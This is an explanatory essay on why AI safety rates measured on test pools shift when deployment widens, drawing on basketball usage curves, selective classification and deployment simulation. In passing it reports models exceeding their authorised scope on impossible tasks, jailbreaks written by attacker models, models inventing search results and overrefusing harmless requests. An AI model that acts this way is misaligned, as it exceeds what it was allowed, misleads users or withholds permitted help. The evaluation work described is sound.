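# How AI safety rates measured on selected tasks change when deployment widens

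## What a safety rate measures and what wider deployment changes

AI developers and outside evaluators usually report an AI system's safety as a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot declines, the share of tasks that an agent (a system that carries out multi-step work with software tools) completes correctly, or the number of incidents per thousand runs or per million miles. Each rate is measured on a limited set of cases. After release, more people use the system, they give it different tasks and wider permissions, and some of them try to misuse it. A rate that was accurate for the test cases may then be too low or too high, though sometimes it is still accurate.

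A per-opportunity rate is the number of events divided by the number of chances for those events to occur. The task pool is the set of prompts, tasks or trips on which someone measured the rate. The deployment scope is the range of users, tasks, permissions and conditions in which people use the system. The pool rarely matches the scope, even when it is large and drawn from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, but they excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex and every conversation with a file attached. Their rates describe only the remaining conversations, as they acknowledge.

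*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main evidence, but denies that a harm rate is a property of the model. The rate depends on how testers provoke the model, the scoring rule they use, the attacker they assume and how they sample cases. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

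### Events and opportunities

For a refusal rate, the opportunity is a prompt and the event is a response that declines it. Developers want a model to refuse many harmful requests and few harmless ones. The share of harmless requests that it declines is its benign refusal rate. A model can score well on harm by refusing too much. *False Floors* (2026) compared 44 models, and the one with the lowest harm refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Anthropic reports results on harmful and harmless requests separately for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a broader event, the "safe completion", which is any response or action that the company's policies do not disallow. A safe completion need not be a refusal, so the two measures can differ on the same prompts.

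The refusal rate of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, varies widely with the pool of tasks. Its safeguards pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gave a figure of about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, and reported that the testing company Vals AI found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible because they cover different pools: ordinary customers, a demanding exam and two fields with strict safeguards. They also use different units, since one session can hold many queries.

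In an agent success rate, the opportunities are attempted tasks and the events are tasks finished correctly. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of work at a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rate treats harmless and harmful failures alike: an agent fails its task whether it stops and reports a problem or deletes the wrong file. The rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the substitute model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

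An incident rate is the number of harmful or unauthorised acts divided by a measure of exposure, such as messages, runs or miles. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their permitted scope when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The 48% is not an estimate of how often ordinary jobs go wrong, because ordinary jobs are seldom impossible.

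A safety rate can look different depending on whether it counts single attempts or all the attempts an attacker gets. If an attack succeeds in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's tests against multi-turn attackers use the stricter count, in which the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all n of the attacker's attempts.

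A safety rate also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses from each model to the same 90 prompts and scored them under several definitions of failure. The gaps between models changed with the definition, because the broader definitions also counted some non-refusals and gibberish.

### How cases enter the pool

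Testers keep tasks that they can grade. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of binary outcomes, such as pass and fail, while 68% tested isolated single exchanges. They describe the usual prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". Tasks with checkable answers tend to have clear instructions, which leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong, so selecting them probably makes agents look safer than they are. Single-exchange tests also miss any harm that builds up over a long conversation. A rigid automatic check can instead make agents look worse than they are, by rejecting work that a person would accept.

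Testers also keep hard cases, because they can't compare models using a test that every model passes. Failure rates on these cases overstate how often models fail in everyday use. OpenAI built its production benchmarks around real conversations that its existing models handled poorly, and the Astra system card warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Williams and colleagues likewise describe the "Challenging Prompts" in OpenAI's system cards as production prompts that had already led a model to misbehave.

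Hard-case selection also distorts comparisons between models. For one fixed test, OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusal training. The attackers targeted earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expected the lower refusal rates it saw in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may lead on a test like this partly because the prompts weren't chosen to defeat it.

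Users also select tasks. They give a system the work they expect it to do well, and after a few failures they stop giving it other work. A failure rate measured on live use therefore understates how often the system would fail on the work people have so far kept from it. This is more an inference from ordinary prudence than a measured result, though OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) raises the related concern that users may adapt to what a new model can do and so change the prompts it receives. Basketball analysts study a similar pattern with usage curves, which plot average performance against how heavily a team uses a player.

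One published figure can carry all of these biases, and they need not cancel out. A benchmark of hard, gradable tasks may overstate how often a model fails in everyday use today and still miss the long, loosely specified jobs that users will bring next year. Kaur requires three things of any inference from a test to deployment: a sample large enough to separate signal from noise, test inputs that represent those of deployment, and robustness beyond the particular prompts in the test. Adding more test cases of the same kind meets only the first requirement, so it does not correct these biases.

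### The rate as a weighted sum

Suppose that every case belongs to one of several types. Let sᵢ be the share of cases of type i, and let rᵢ be the rate within that type. The overall rate is

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

and with N cases the expected number of incidents is N × R. Wider deployment can change the shares, the rates within types, or N.

A change in the shares, called a mix shift, changes R even if the system behaves exactly as before on every type. Figures from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) give a rough example. Requests about malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the paper's training prompts and 11.8% of its test prompts. Before the improvement the paper reports, models responded harmfully to 24.2% of the test prompts in this category. The category adds about 2.9 percentage points to the overall harmful response rate at the test set's share, and would add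 about 0.5 at the training set's share.

The rates within types can change too. The paper's training method cut the malware figure to 3.8%, which brings the category's contribution on the same test prompts below half a point. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment of biological misuse risk, describes a larger change. With the system's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused the requests in one benchmark. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same benchmark. Rates within a type can also change without any action by the developer, for instance when attackers learn which prompts work.

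Increasing the number of queries, N, raises the expected number of failures proportionally without changing the failure rate, R. At one failure per 100,000 queries, a million queries produce 10 expected failures and a billion produce 10,000.

Yu and colleagues use the same decomposition to reinterpret published refusal rates. They multiply a model's failure rate in each harm category by the category's prevalence in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Sexual content has a prevalence of 5.93% there and self-harm 0.05%. A model that failed on 10% of the prompts in both categories would therefore produce about 593 failures per 100,000 prompts in the one and 5 in the other, although a benchmark would show two identical scores. (The count ignores severity, and a self-harm failure may well be the worse event.)

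The method takes prevalence from conversations written by real users, but it takes the failure rate from benchmark prompts written mostly by a language model. Multiplying the two gives a sound estimate only if benchmark prompts in a category are about as difficult as real ones, and the selection of hard cases is a reason to doubt that they are.

The same doubt applies to any set of types, because an analyst chooses the labels and cases under one label differ. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct clusters, such as operational planning and narrative role-play. If wider deployment brings more planning and less role-play, an analyst using the single label will record a changed rate within the type, while one using finer labels will record a mix shift. This matters because a developer that has measured each type separately can forecast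 the effect of a new mix from traffic data alone, but needs new tests if the rate within a type changes.

### A pilot that grows tenfold

In this invented example, only the task mix and volume change, while the system stays the same. A company runs an agent on 1 million tasks in a pilot. Of these tasks, 90% are easy and 10% are hard. The agent fails on 0.1% of the easy tasks and 2% of the hard ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. The company then opens the agent to all its customers, who bring 10 million tasks, 60% easy and 40% hard. The overall failure rate rises to 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%.

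| | Tasks | Easy / hard | Failures, easy | Failures, hard | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,000,000 | 90% / 10% | 900 | 2,000 | 0.29% |
| Added by the expansion | 9,000,000 | 57% / 43% | 5,100 | 78,000 | 0.92% |
| Wider deployment, total | 10,000,000 | 60% / 40% | 6,000 | 80,000 | 0.86% |

Failures rise almost thirtyfold, from 2,900 to 86,000, though the agent is no worse at any kind of task. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same as in the pilot, 10 million tasks would have produced 29,000 failures. The shift towards hard tasks adds the other 57,000.

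The average rate, 0.86% in this example, covers all cases in the current scope. The marginal rate covers only the cases that an expansion adds. Here, the expansion adds 83,100 failures over 9 million tasks, a marginal rate of about 0.92%, which is more than three times the pilot rate. A company deciding whether to expand needs the marginal rate, because the pilot's tasks will continue whatever it decides. A high marginal rate can be hard to see in the average, particularly when deployment grows in small steps. If the company had added only 100,000 tasks with the same 0.92% failure rate, the average would have risen from 0.29% to 0.35%, which a team could mistake for noise.

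Improvement can be just as hard to see in the average. If engineers halved the failure rate on hard tasks to 1% during the full expansion, the overall rate would still rise from 0.29% to 0.46%. To keep it at 0.29%, they would have to cut the hard-task rate to about 0.58%. Even eliminating failures on hard tasks would not keep the total at 2,900, because the easy tasks alone would produce 6,000.

The example assumes that new tasks are harder than old ones, which is the most disputed point. If the expansion had instead raised the share of easy tasks to 95%, the failure rate would have fallen to about 0.2%, and the pilot would have overstated the danger per task. We cannot determine by arithmetic which way the mix will shift or whether the failure rate for each type of task will stay the same.

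One view is that wider deployment adds harder cases than those already tried, so a safety rate measured at narrow scope will get worse. Another is that a measured rate predicts the rate in wider deployment well if testers sample real traffic, as OpenAI does when it replays past conversations with a new model before release. A third is that the average rate is the wrong measure for rare and severe harm, even where it predicts the average in wider deployment well.

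## The view that added cases are harder than those already tried: the lesson from basketball

A basketball player who can choose when to shoot takes the open shots and passes up many of the contested ones. If the team wants more shots from that player, most of the extra ones have to be the kind the player used to pass up. An AI system's first cases are often selected similarly. The developer opens the system to work it handles well, customers give it jobs they trust it with, or a filter lets it answer only when it is confident. Expansion then adds the cases that were held back, so a rate measured on the earlier cases makes the system look safer than it will be on the new ones. Basketball analysts have argued about this effect for more than twenty years and have run into most of the problems an AI evaluator would face in measuring it.

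### Korver's shots and the corner three

In the 2014–15 season, Kyle Korver of the Atlanta Hawks led the National Basketball Association (NBA) in true shooting percentage, which is roughly half the points a player scores per shot, free throws included. His figure of 0.699 meant he scored about 1.4 points per shot, while the Hawks averaged about 1.09 points per possession (one turn with the ball). Yet Korver took only eight shots a game, less than a tenth of the team's total. Skinner and Goldman (2015), in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball*, asked whether he should have taken many more.

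The Hawks could have designed more plays to end with a Korver shot, but opponents would have learned to guard him more closely. Korver could also have shot in situations where he normally passed, which would have meant taking contested shots. Skinner and Goldman expect his average to fall either way, but for different reasons. Closer guarding would make the shots he was already taking worse, while accepting contested shots would leave his open shots as good as they were and change only the mix.

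Skinner and Goldman conclude that no single number can describe how good a player or a play is. They describe a play by its usage curve, f(p), which is the average points it yields when the team runs it on a fraction p of its possessions. The analyst Dean Oliver had proposed the idea for individual players in *Basketball on Paper* (2004), calling it a "skill curve". A highly skilled player's curve declines only a little as usage grows, while a weaker player's drops steeply.

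They illustrate the curve with an invented team that is deciding how often to shoot three-pointers from the corner. The average corner three brings f(p) = 2(1 − p) points, so it is worth almost 2 points when the team rarely tries it and almost nothing when the team tries it every time. Everything else the team does brings a constant 1.0. The team's points per possession are then

F(p) = p × 2(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 1.0 = 1 + p − 2p²

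The slope of F is 1 − 4p, which reaches zero at p = 0.25, so the team scores most when a quarter of its shots are corner threes.

| Share of shots that are corner threes | Average points per corner three | Marginal value of one more | Team points per possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.08 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.125 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

At the optimum, the corner three still averages 1.5 points, half a point more than the team's other options, but one more attempt would add only 1.0, the same as any other shot. A coach who looked only at averages would keep calling for more corner threes until the averages matched, at 50%. The team would then score 1.0 per possession, the same as if it had attempted no corner threes.

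Skinner and Goldman generalise this into the allocative efficiency criterion, under which a team does best when every option it uses has the same marginal value. In other words, each player's worst shots should be about as good as their teammates' worst shots. The best player will then have the best average, but that is no reason to give that player more shots.

An earlier paper, *The price of anarchy in basketball* (Skinner, 2011), applied the idea to the shooting guard Ray Allen by fitting a straight line to his season averages. On that line, Allen's true shooting percentage is 0.75 − 0.62x when he takes a fraction x of his team's shots, so he averages about 0.63 at 20% of the shots and about 0.50 at 40%. The shots he adds in going from 20% to 40% do much worse than either average. His total output rises from 0.2 × 0.626 = 0.125 to 0.4 × 0.502 = 0.201, a gain of 0.076 from an extra 0.2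 of the team's shots, or about 0.38 per added shot. In points, his average drops from 1.25 to 1.00 per shot, while the added shots average about 0.76.

When the average falls in a straight line, the marginal value falls twice as fast, so someone who watches only the average will underestimate how poor the new cases are. However, 0.38 is the team's net gain per extra shot, which may differ from the value of the extra shots themselves. If defenders respond to Allen's extra shots by guarding him more closely, he also does worse on shots he would have taken anyway, and the extra shots are better than 0.38. The team can still use 0.38 to decide whether he should shoot more.

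Skinner then gave Allen four imaginary teammates who always shoot at 0.50. If the team keeps passing to Allen until he shoots no better than they do, he takes about 40% of the shots and the team shoots 0.50. If he takes only about 20%, the team shoots 0.525. That difference of 2.5 percentage points is larger than the standard deviation between NBA teams in 2008–09, which was 1.6.

### Measuring the slope

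Teams record the shots that players take, but as Skinner (2016) points out in *Freelance Friday*, nobody observes how many of the passed-up shots would have gone in. Analysts have to infer the quality of those shots from what happens when a player's share of the work changes.

Paine's *Optimizing the ’95 Rockets* describes two early attempts to measure how a player's efficiency changes with usage, the percentage of team possessions that the player finishes while on the court. In 2005 Oliver ran a regression on individual players and found that each extra percentage point of usage lowered a player's efficiency by about 0.6 points per 100 possessions. A player who scored 106 points per 100 possessions at 20% usage would drop to 103 at 25%. Players with low usage lost about twice as much per percentage point as players with high usage.

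Such a regression mixes two effects. Players may score less efficiently because they shoot more, but coaches also give more shots to players who are scoring well, which hides part of the decline. In 2008 Eli Witus tried to avoid this problem by studying lineups, the five players on court together. Each player has a usual level of usage, but the five levels must add up to 100%. When five frequent shooters play together, some of them have to shoot less than usual, and five role players have to shoot more. The changes can be large. Sandholtz, Mortensen and Bornn (2019), in *Measuring Spatial Allocative Efficiency in Basketball*, found that Kyrie Irving took 9.2 more shots per 36 minutes in his most-used lineup without LeBron James than in the starting lineup with him. Witus compared each lineup's actual scoring with what its players' season averages predicted, and estimated that efficiency falls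 by 1.25 points per 100 possessions for each percentage point increase in usage.

A 2013 replication applied the same design to five regular seasons, with 52,900 lineups and 1,073,818 possessions. For example, two Denver lineups from 2010 shared four players, but the fifth was Carmelo Anthony in one, with a usage of 33.4%, and Joey Graham in the other, at 16.2%. Based on season averages, both lineups should have scored about 113.5 points per 100 possessions. The lineup with Anthony scored 109.6 and the one with Graham scored 103.5, presumably in part because, without Anthony, the other four had to take shots he would have taken. The replication's estimated slope accounts for about half of that gap.

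These estimates are in different units. The replication's slope is about 0.9 points per 100 possessions for each percentage point of the lineup's average usage, whereas Oliver's 0.6 is for one player's usage. The 0.9 can be compared with Oliver's figure, because if all five players give up one percentage point of usage each and the lineup scores 0.9 more, each player's own efficiency has risen by about 0.9 on average. The replication's individual figure of 0.2 is not comparable, because it measures the change in the whole lineup's scoring when one player's usage changes by one percentage point. Allen's slope of 0.62 is in true shooting percentage, which is half of points per shot, so it equals about 1.24 points per 100 shots for each percentage point of the team's shots.

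| Estimate | Evidence | Points lost per 100 possessions for each extra percentage point of one player's usage |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver, 2005 | Regression on individual players | 0.6 |
| Witus, 2008 | Lineups, part of one season | 1.25 |
| Replication, 2013 | 52,900 lineups, five seasons | 0.9 to 1.0 (0.6 on a simpler measure of scoring) |
| Skinner, 2011 | One player's season averages | 1.24, per 100 shots |

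Even if a player's average falls by only about one point per 100 possessions for each added percentage point of usage, the added possessions can be much less productive than the earlier ones. If a player who scores 107 points per 100 possessions goes from 20% usage to 25%, the average drops to 104 at Oliver's slope, and the added possessions bring only 92 points per 100. At Witus's slope, they bring about 76.

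The agreement between the estimates is weaker than the table suggests. Witus and the replication share a design and some of the same data, and Allen is a single player whom Skinner chose because his role had varied. The replication's regressions also explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between lineups. The fit rose to 95% when its author pooled the lineups into nine usage bands, because this averaged out most of the noise. The slope therefore describes lineups in general fairly well but predicts very little about any one lineup. Later articles often reuse the early numbers. Basketball-Reference's *Which Teams Are Allocating Their Possessions Efficiently?* applied slopes of 1.65, 1.24 and 0.82 to players with low, middling and high usage. These slopes aren't new evidence, because they closely match a blend of Oliver's and Witus's results that Paine had made for the Rockets article.

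Academic researchers have looked for better sources of variation. Matthew Goldman and Justin Rao used the shot clock, which limits how long a team may hold the ball, and analysed more than 400,000 possessions from 2006 to 2010, according to 80 Percent Mental's *New Study Identifies NBA Players Who Shoot Too Much*. As the clock runs down, players have to accept shots they would have refused ten seconds earlier, however well they are playing that day. The results of those shots suggest how players would do on shots they usually refuse. Skinner and Goldman report that, by this method, guards have flatter usage curves than forwards and centres, and high scorers have flatter curves than low scorers.

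In later work, Goldman and Rao estimated the cut-off, the worst shot that common lineups would take at each moment. It fell almost exactly in step with the value of keeping the ball. This is good evidence for the view's premise that skilled people take the good opportunities first and have a fair sense of where to stop. It doesn't give a slope that analysts could apply to any player, and Skinner and Goldman still called a robust method of measuring usage curves "a prominent challenge".

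### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that coaches decide who shoots, so usage and ability move together. The blog post *usage vs efficiency and blatant plug 2* (2009) notes that players whose shot volume changes a lot would be the best to study, but they are also the players who developed most. *Which Offensive Rate Stats Stay the Most Consistent When a Player Changes Roles* (Paine, 2010) examined 1,036 players whose usage had changed sharply, and a reader commented that usage often falls because age or injury has reduced a player's ability.

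Both points are sound, but they don't help the sceptics much. If improving players get more shots and declining players get fewer, efficiency in the raw data will hold steady or even rise with usage, even if the true effect of higher usage is a decline. This bias may be one reason why Oliver's slope for individual players was only half the slope Witus found with lineups.

Paine's own result is a year-to-year correlation, which can't show whether efficiency fell when usage rose. Among the players who changed roles, true shooting percentage in one year correlated with the next year's at only 0.627, against 0.905 for assist rate and 0.932 for offensive rebounding. Paine took this as support for skill curves. It fits them, but shooting percentages would also correlate poorly if they were noisier than rebounding figures.

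Sandholtz and colleagues report what looks like a direct counterexample. In 224,567 shots by 433 players in the 2016–17 season, players who shot more often tended to score slightly fewer points per shot. Within every region of the court, however, the relation was positive, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The comparison is between different players, and it shows that those who shoot well from a given spot shoot from there more often, as they should. It doesn't show that shooting more does no harm. The reversal does weaken any usage curve drawn from the league-wide scatter plot, because much of that pattern came from where players shot. Tristan Thompson, for example, had a high average mainly because he took nearly all his shots right beside the basket.

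Coaches' choices can produce very high rates. In the 2023–24 season the Dallas Mavericks scored 151 points per 100 possessions that Dwight Powell finished, the best individual figure on record, while Powell used 9.3% of possessions. In *NBA Offenses Got More Efficient by Giving Fewer Shots to the Most Efficient Players*, Paine attributes the figure to Powell's role. Powell mostly finished close to the basket after a pass or a rebound, and a bigger role would have required other kinds of play. Coaches have become better at confining players to what they do well, and the link between usage and efficiency has weakened while the league has scored more. Some analysts now correct for role before they compare players. The site databallr (2026) adds a term for the difficulty of a player's mix of plays to the usual measure of shooting efficiency, much as an evaluator might adjust a failure rate for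 the mix of tasks.

There is also a conceptual objection that a usage curve assumes one path of expansion, when a coach could choose among several. The 2009 post raises the questions of whether a player's next shot would be a forced three-pointer or a jump shot in the lane, and whether going from 10% to 11% of possessions is the same as going from 29% to 30%. The objection applies at least as strongly to AI, since a developer can expand by adding users, languages, tools or permissions, and each could have its own curve.

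Skinner does not model the defence explicitly, and in effect assumes that it always responds to a player's extra shots in the same way. Real defences also adapt by choosing how closely to guard a player, and he concedes that allowing for this might weaken his main conclusions. A curve estimated against one set of opponents may therefore be wrong for another.

The Ray Allen line is particularly fragile. Skinner left Allen's first three seasons out of the fit because Allen was still improving. This is reasonable, but young players tend to have smaller roles and lower efficiency, so including those seasons would probably have flattened the line. Skinner himself calls the paper a "plausibility argument" and writes that nobody has extracted a skill curve from data in a generally accepted way. In his 2016 article, he also says he suspects that NBA teams overuse their best options, but that this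 remains unproven.

His model implies that if a team gives Allen the ball until his average matches his teammates', it shoots 0.50 with or without him, so losing its star would not hurt it. Basketball-Reference's *Losing Your (Inefficient) Leading Scorer Hurts Your Team* compared teams' results with and without an inefficient leading scorer, adjusting for home advantage and the strength of opponents, and found that losing him does hurt the team. Teammates seem to get worse when they have to take the missing player's shots, as usage curves predict, whereas the model assumes they keep shooting 0.50.

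The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The lineup studies are the most persuasive because a player's usage in them varies within a single season, depending on who else is on the court. But they don't show which of the five players took the extra shots, and the 2013 replication did not account for the quality of the opposing defence.

### Systems that may decline to answer

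Machine-learning researchers can measure a similar curve directly. They let a system abstain when it is unsure, and then observe how its error rate changes as they make it answer more. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off, building on work by Chow from 1957 and 1970 on classifiers with an option to reject. Their system has two parts, a classifier f that gives answers and a selection function g that decides whether to accept a case. Coverage is the expected share of cases that g accepts, E[g(X)]. Risk is the average loss on those accepted cases:

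risk = E[loss × g(X)] / E[g(X)]

If every error counts as a loss of 1, risk is the error rate among the answers given. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) turns this curve into a design problem, in which an engineer sets a tolerable error rate and looks for the selection function that answers the most cases without exceeding it.

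If a system accepted cases strictly from easiest to hardest, its risk could never fall as coverage grew, because each new case would be at least as hard as the earlier ones. Real confidence scores order cases imperfectly, but often well enough that risk rises steeply with coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested the language model Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. One of their filters samples several answers to each question and withholds the answer when the samples disagree in meaning by more than a set amount, which they varied.

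| Share of questions answered | Error rate among all answers | Error rate among the questions added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 3.24% | |
| 60% | 8.57% | about 26% |
| 79% | 19.35% | about 54% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Per 100 questions, the model gives about 1.5 wrong answers at the lowest coverage, 5.2 at the middle one and 15.3 at the highest. The final step adds 19 answers, and more than half of them (about 10) are wrong. An operator who judged that step by the new average would see an error rate of only 19%.

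This evidence is cleaner than anything from basketball. The model answers every question before the filter decides whether to show the answer, so the researchers can grade the answers that the filter withheld. The evidence also avoids two complications of the basketball data, which are that defences adapt and that players can improve with age between one row and the next.

The steepness of the curve depends on how good the filter is. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for accuracy and then applied two filters to the same answers, on a harder set of questions called Natural Questions. With the filter based on disagreement, error rose only from 34.8% at 57% coverage to 37.0% at 77%. With a filter trained to predict correctness from the model's internal states, it rose from 28.3% to 35.2%. The worse filter produced the flatter curve because its error rate was already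 nearly as high at narrow scope as at wider scope. So a rate that holds steady as scope grows may only mean that the original selection failed to pick out the easy cases.

A better filter can also raise coverage and reduce error at once. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9% of one question set at a 10% error rate when the filter was a simple likelihood-based score. When the model checked its own answers, it could answer 46.3%. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector for Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while error among the answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. When they applied the selector to another question set without refitting it, it scored worse than a system that never answered, under a scoring rule that penalises mistakes. A new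 pool of cases can thus break the ordering on which the curve depends, and the old curve then can't be used to predict the new error rate.

### How deployment differs from a basketball season

The basketball analogy holds best where someone competent has already picked out the easy cases. Many AI products begin with a limited release for work the developer has checked, and people probably choose tasks for agents in a similar way. The analogy fails where the first cases were unusually hard, as in benchmarks built from earlier models' failures, which resemble contested shots. Applying the lesson to a safety rate therefore requires knowing who chose the cases and why. Attackers are like the defenders who crowd a shooter, since they have more reason to study a system that many people use.

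A larger difference is that a basketball team has a roughly fixed number of possessions. Every shot Allen takes is one a teammate can't, so the team only has to decide how to divide them. A company can add nine million tasks to its agent's workload without taking any away from anyone. Quality then falls while the number of tasks grows, and the number of failures has no natural limit.

The allocative efficiency criterion still applies, but the comparison changes. For each added task, the company has to compare the AI's performance with what would have happened otherwise. If employees would have done the work and made more mistakes, a high marginal failure rate may be acceptable. If nobody would have attempted it, every failure is an additional one. The closest AI equivalent to a lineup is a service that divides requests between models, as Anthropic does when it passes some of Claude Fable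 5's queries to Claude Opus 4.8. The operator of such a service can compare the models' marginal failure rates much as a coach would compare players.

AI systems also improve faster than basketball players do. Usage curves in basketball shift over decades. Nylon Calculus' *Revisiting the limits of usage and efficiency* counted the seasons in which a player combined usage above 28% with true shooting above 55%. There were 99 in the 25 years up to 2003–04 and 131 in the next 15, so the yearly average more than doubled, partly because of rule changes and more three-point shooting. Within one season, an analyst can treat a player's curve as fixed, but a developer may replace its model with a better one in the middle of an expansion.

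When a model improves and its use expands, the error rate can rise or fall depending on which change has the larger effect. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer more accurately and kept the same kind of filter. At 60% coverage, error on TriviaQA fell from 8.57% to 5.28%, but at 79% coverage the improved model's error rate was 16.14%. An operator who used the better model to extend coverage from 60% to 79% would therefore have seen the error rate nearly double. Judging by a straight line between the published points, the operator could have extended coverage only to about two-thirds of the questions while keeping the error rate at 8.57%. Some improvements between models are much larger, and after one like the fall from 48% to zero in OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks, a usage curve drawn for the older model would be of little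 use.

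## The view that sampling real traffic makes rates predictable

Basketball players' success rates fall as they shoot more because they take the easy shots first. OpenAI's hard test sets have the opposite bias because testers filled them with cases that earlier models got wrong. A tester can avoid both problems by drawing test cases at random from real use, so that each kind of case appears as often in the test as in practice. This is called representative sampling, and its supporters argue that a rate measured this way will predict the rate after release. The most developed version is deployment simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026 and uses in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models.

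### What hard tests are for

Supporters of sampling accept that hard tests are useful. Williams and colleagues point out that developers use tests before release both to stress a model in situations that users will rarely create and to estimate how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Hard sets such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts serve the first purpose, so it is a mistake to read their failure rates as forecasts of ordinary use.

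Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 show that such a reading can be badly wrong. A turn here is one reply by the model.

| Type of unsafe output | Share of replies to Challenging Prompts | Replies per 100,000 turns in production |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

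The hard set overstates harassment by a factor of about 330, sexual content by about 60, and graphic violence by more than 1,200, so no single correction factor would recover the production rates. It understates extremism, for which there were no failures on the hard set but some in production. The ranking is also unreliable, because harassment is three times as common as sexual content on the hard set but a little over half as common in production.

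A hard-set score can also change for unexpected reasons. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of safe replies in the hate category fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

A random sample of traffic has no such selection. Developers also don't have to imagine each kind of failure in advance, because the sample already contains whatever users bring. Williams and colleagues argue that the two remaining practical questions are whether the sample is large enough and whether the people or programs searching it can spot misbehaviour.

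### How to simulate a deployment

Deployment simulation replays old conversations with a new model. It has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from the current model's recent traffic. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
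3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each item, which is a prompt that instructs another model how to label replies. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

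Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate of some behaviour when model X answers prefixes taken from model Y's deployment, and r(X) for the rate once X is live. The method uses r(X → Y) to estimate r(X). In the weighted sum R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …, it measures the rate within each type, rᵢ, on the new model, but takes the shares, sᵢ, from the old model's traffic. So it can detect a change in how the model behaves, but it assumes that the mix of cases stays much the same.

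The method also simulates only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix, and the user never responds to the new model's reply. In preliminary trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4's deployment and about 200,000 each from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of content that OpenAI disallows, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on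 the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

### How well the forecasts did

The researchers compared the simulation with two methods that required fewer resources. In one, they used the Challenging Prompts, and in the other, they guessed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

The simulation was best at predicting the direction of change. Among disallowed-content categories whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. The simulation's accuracy was 84% when the dishonesty categories, which have no Challenging Prompts, were included.

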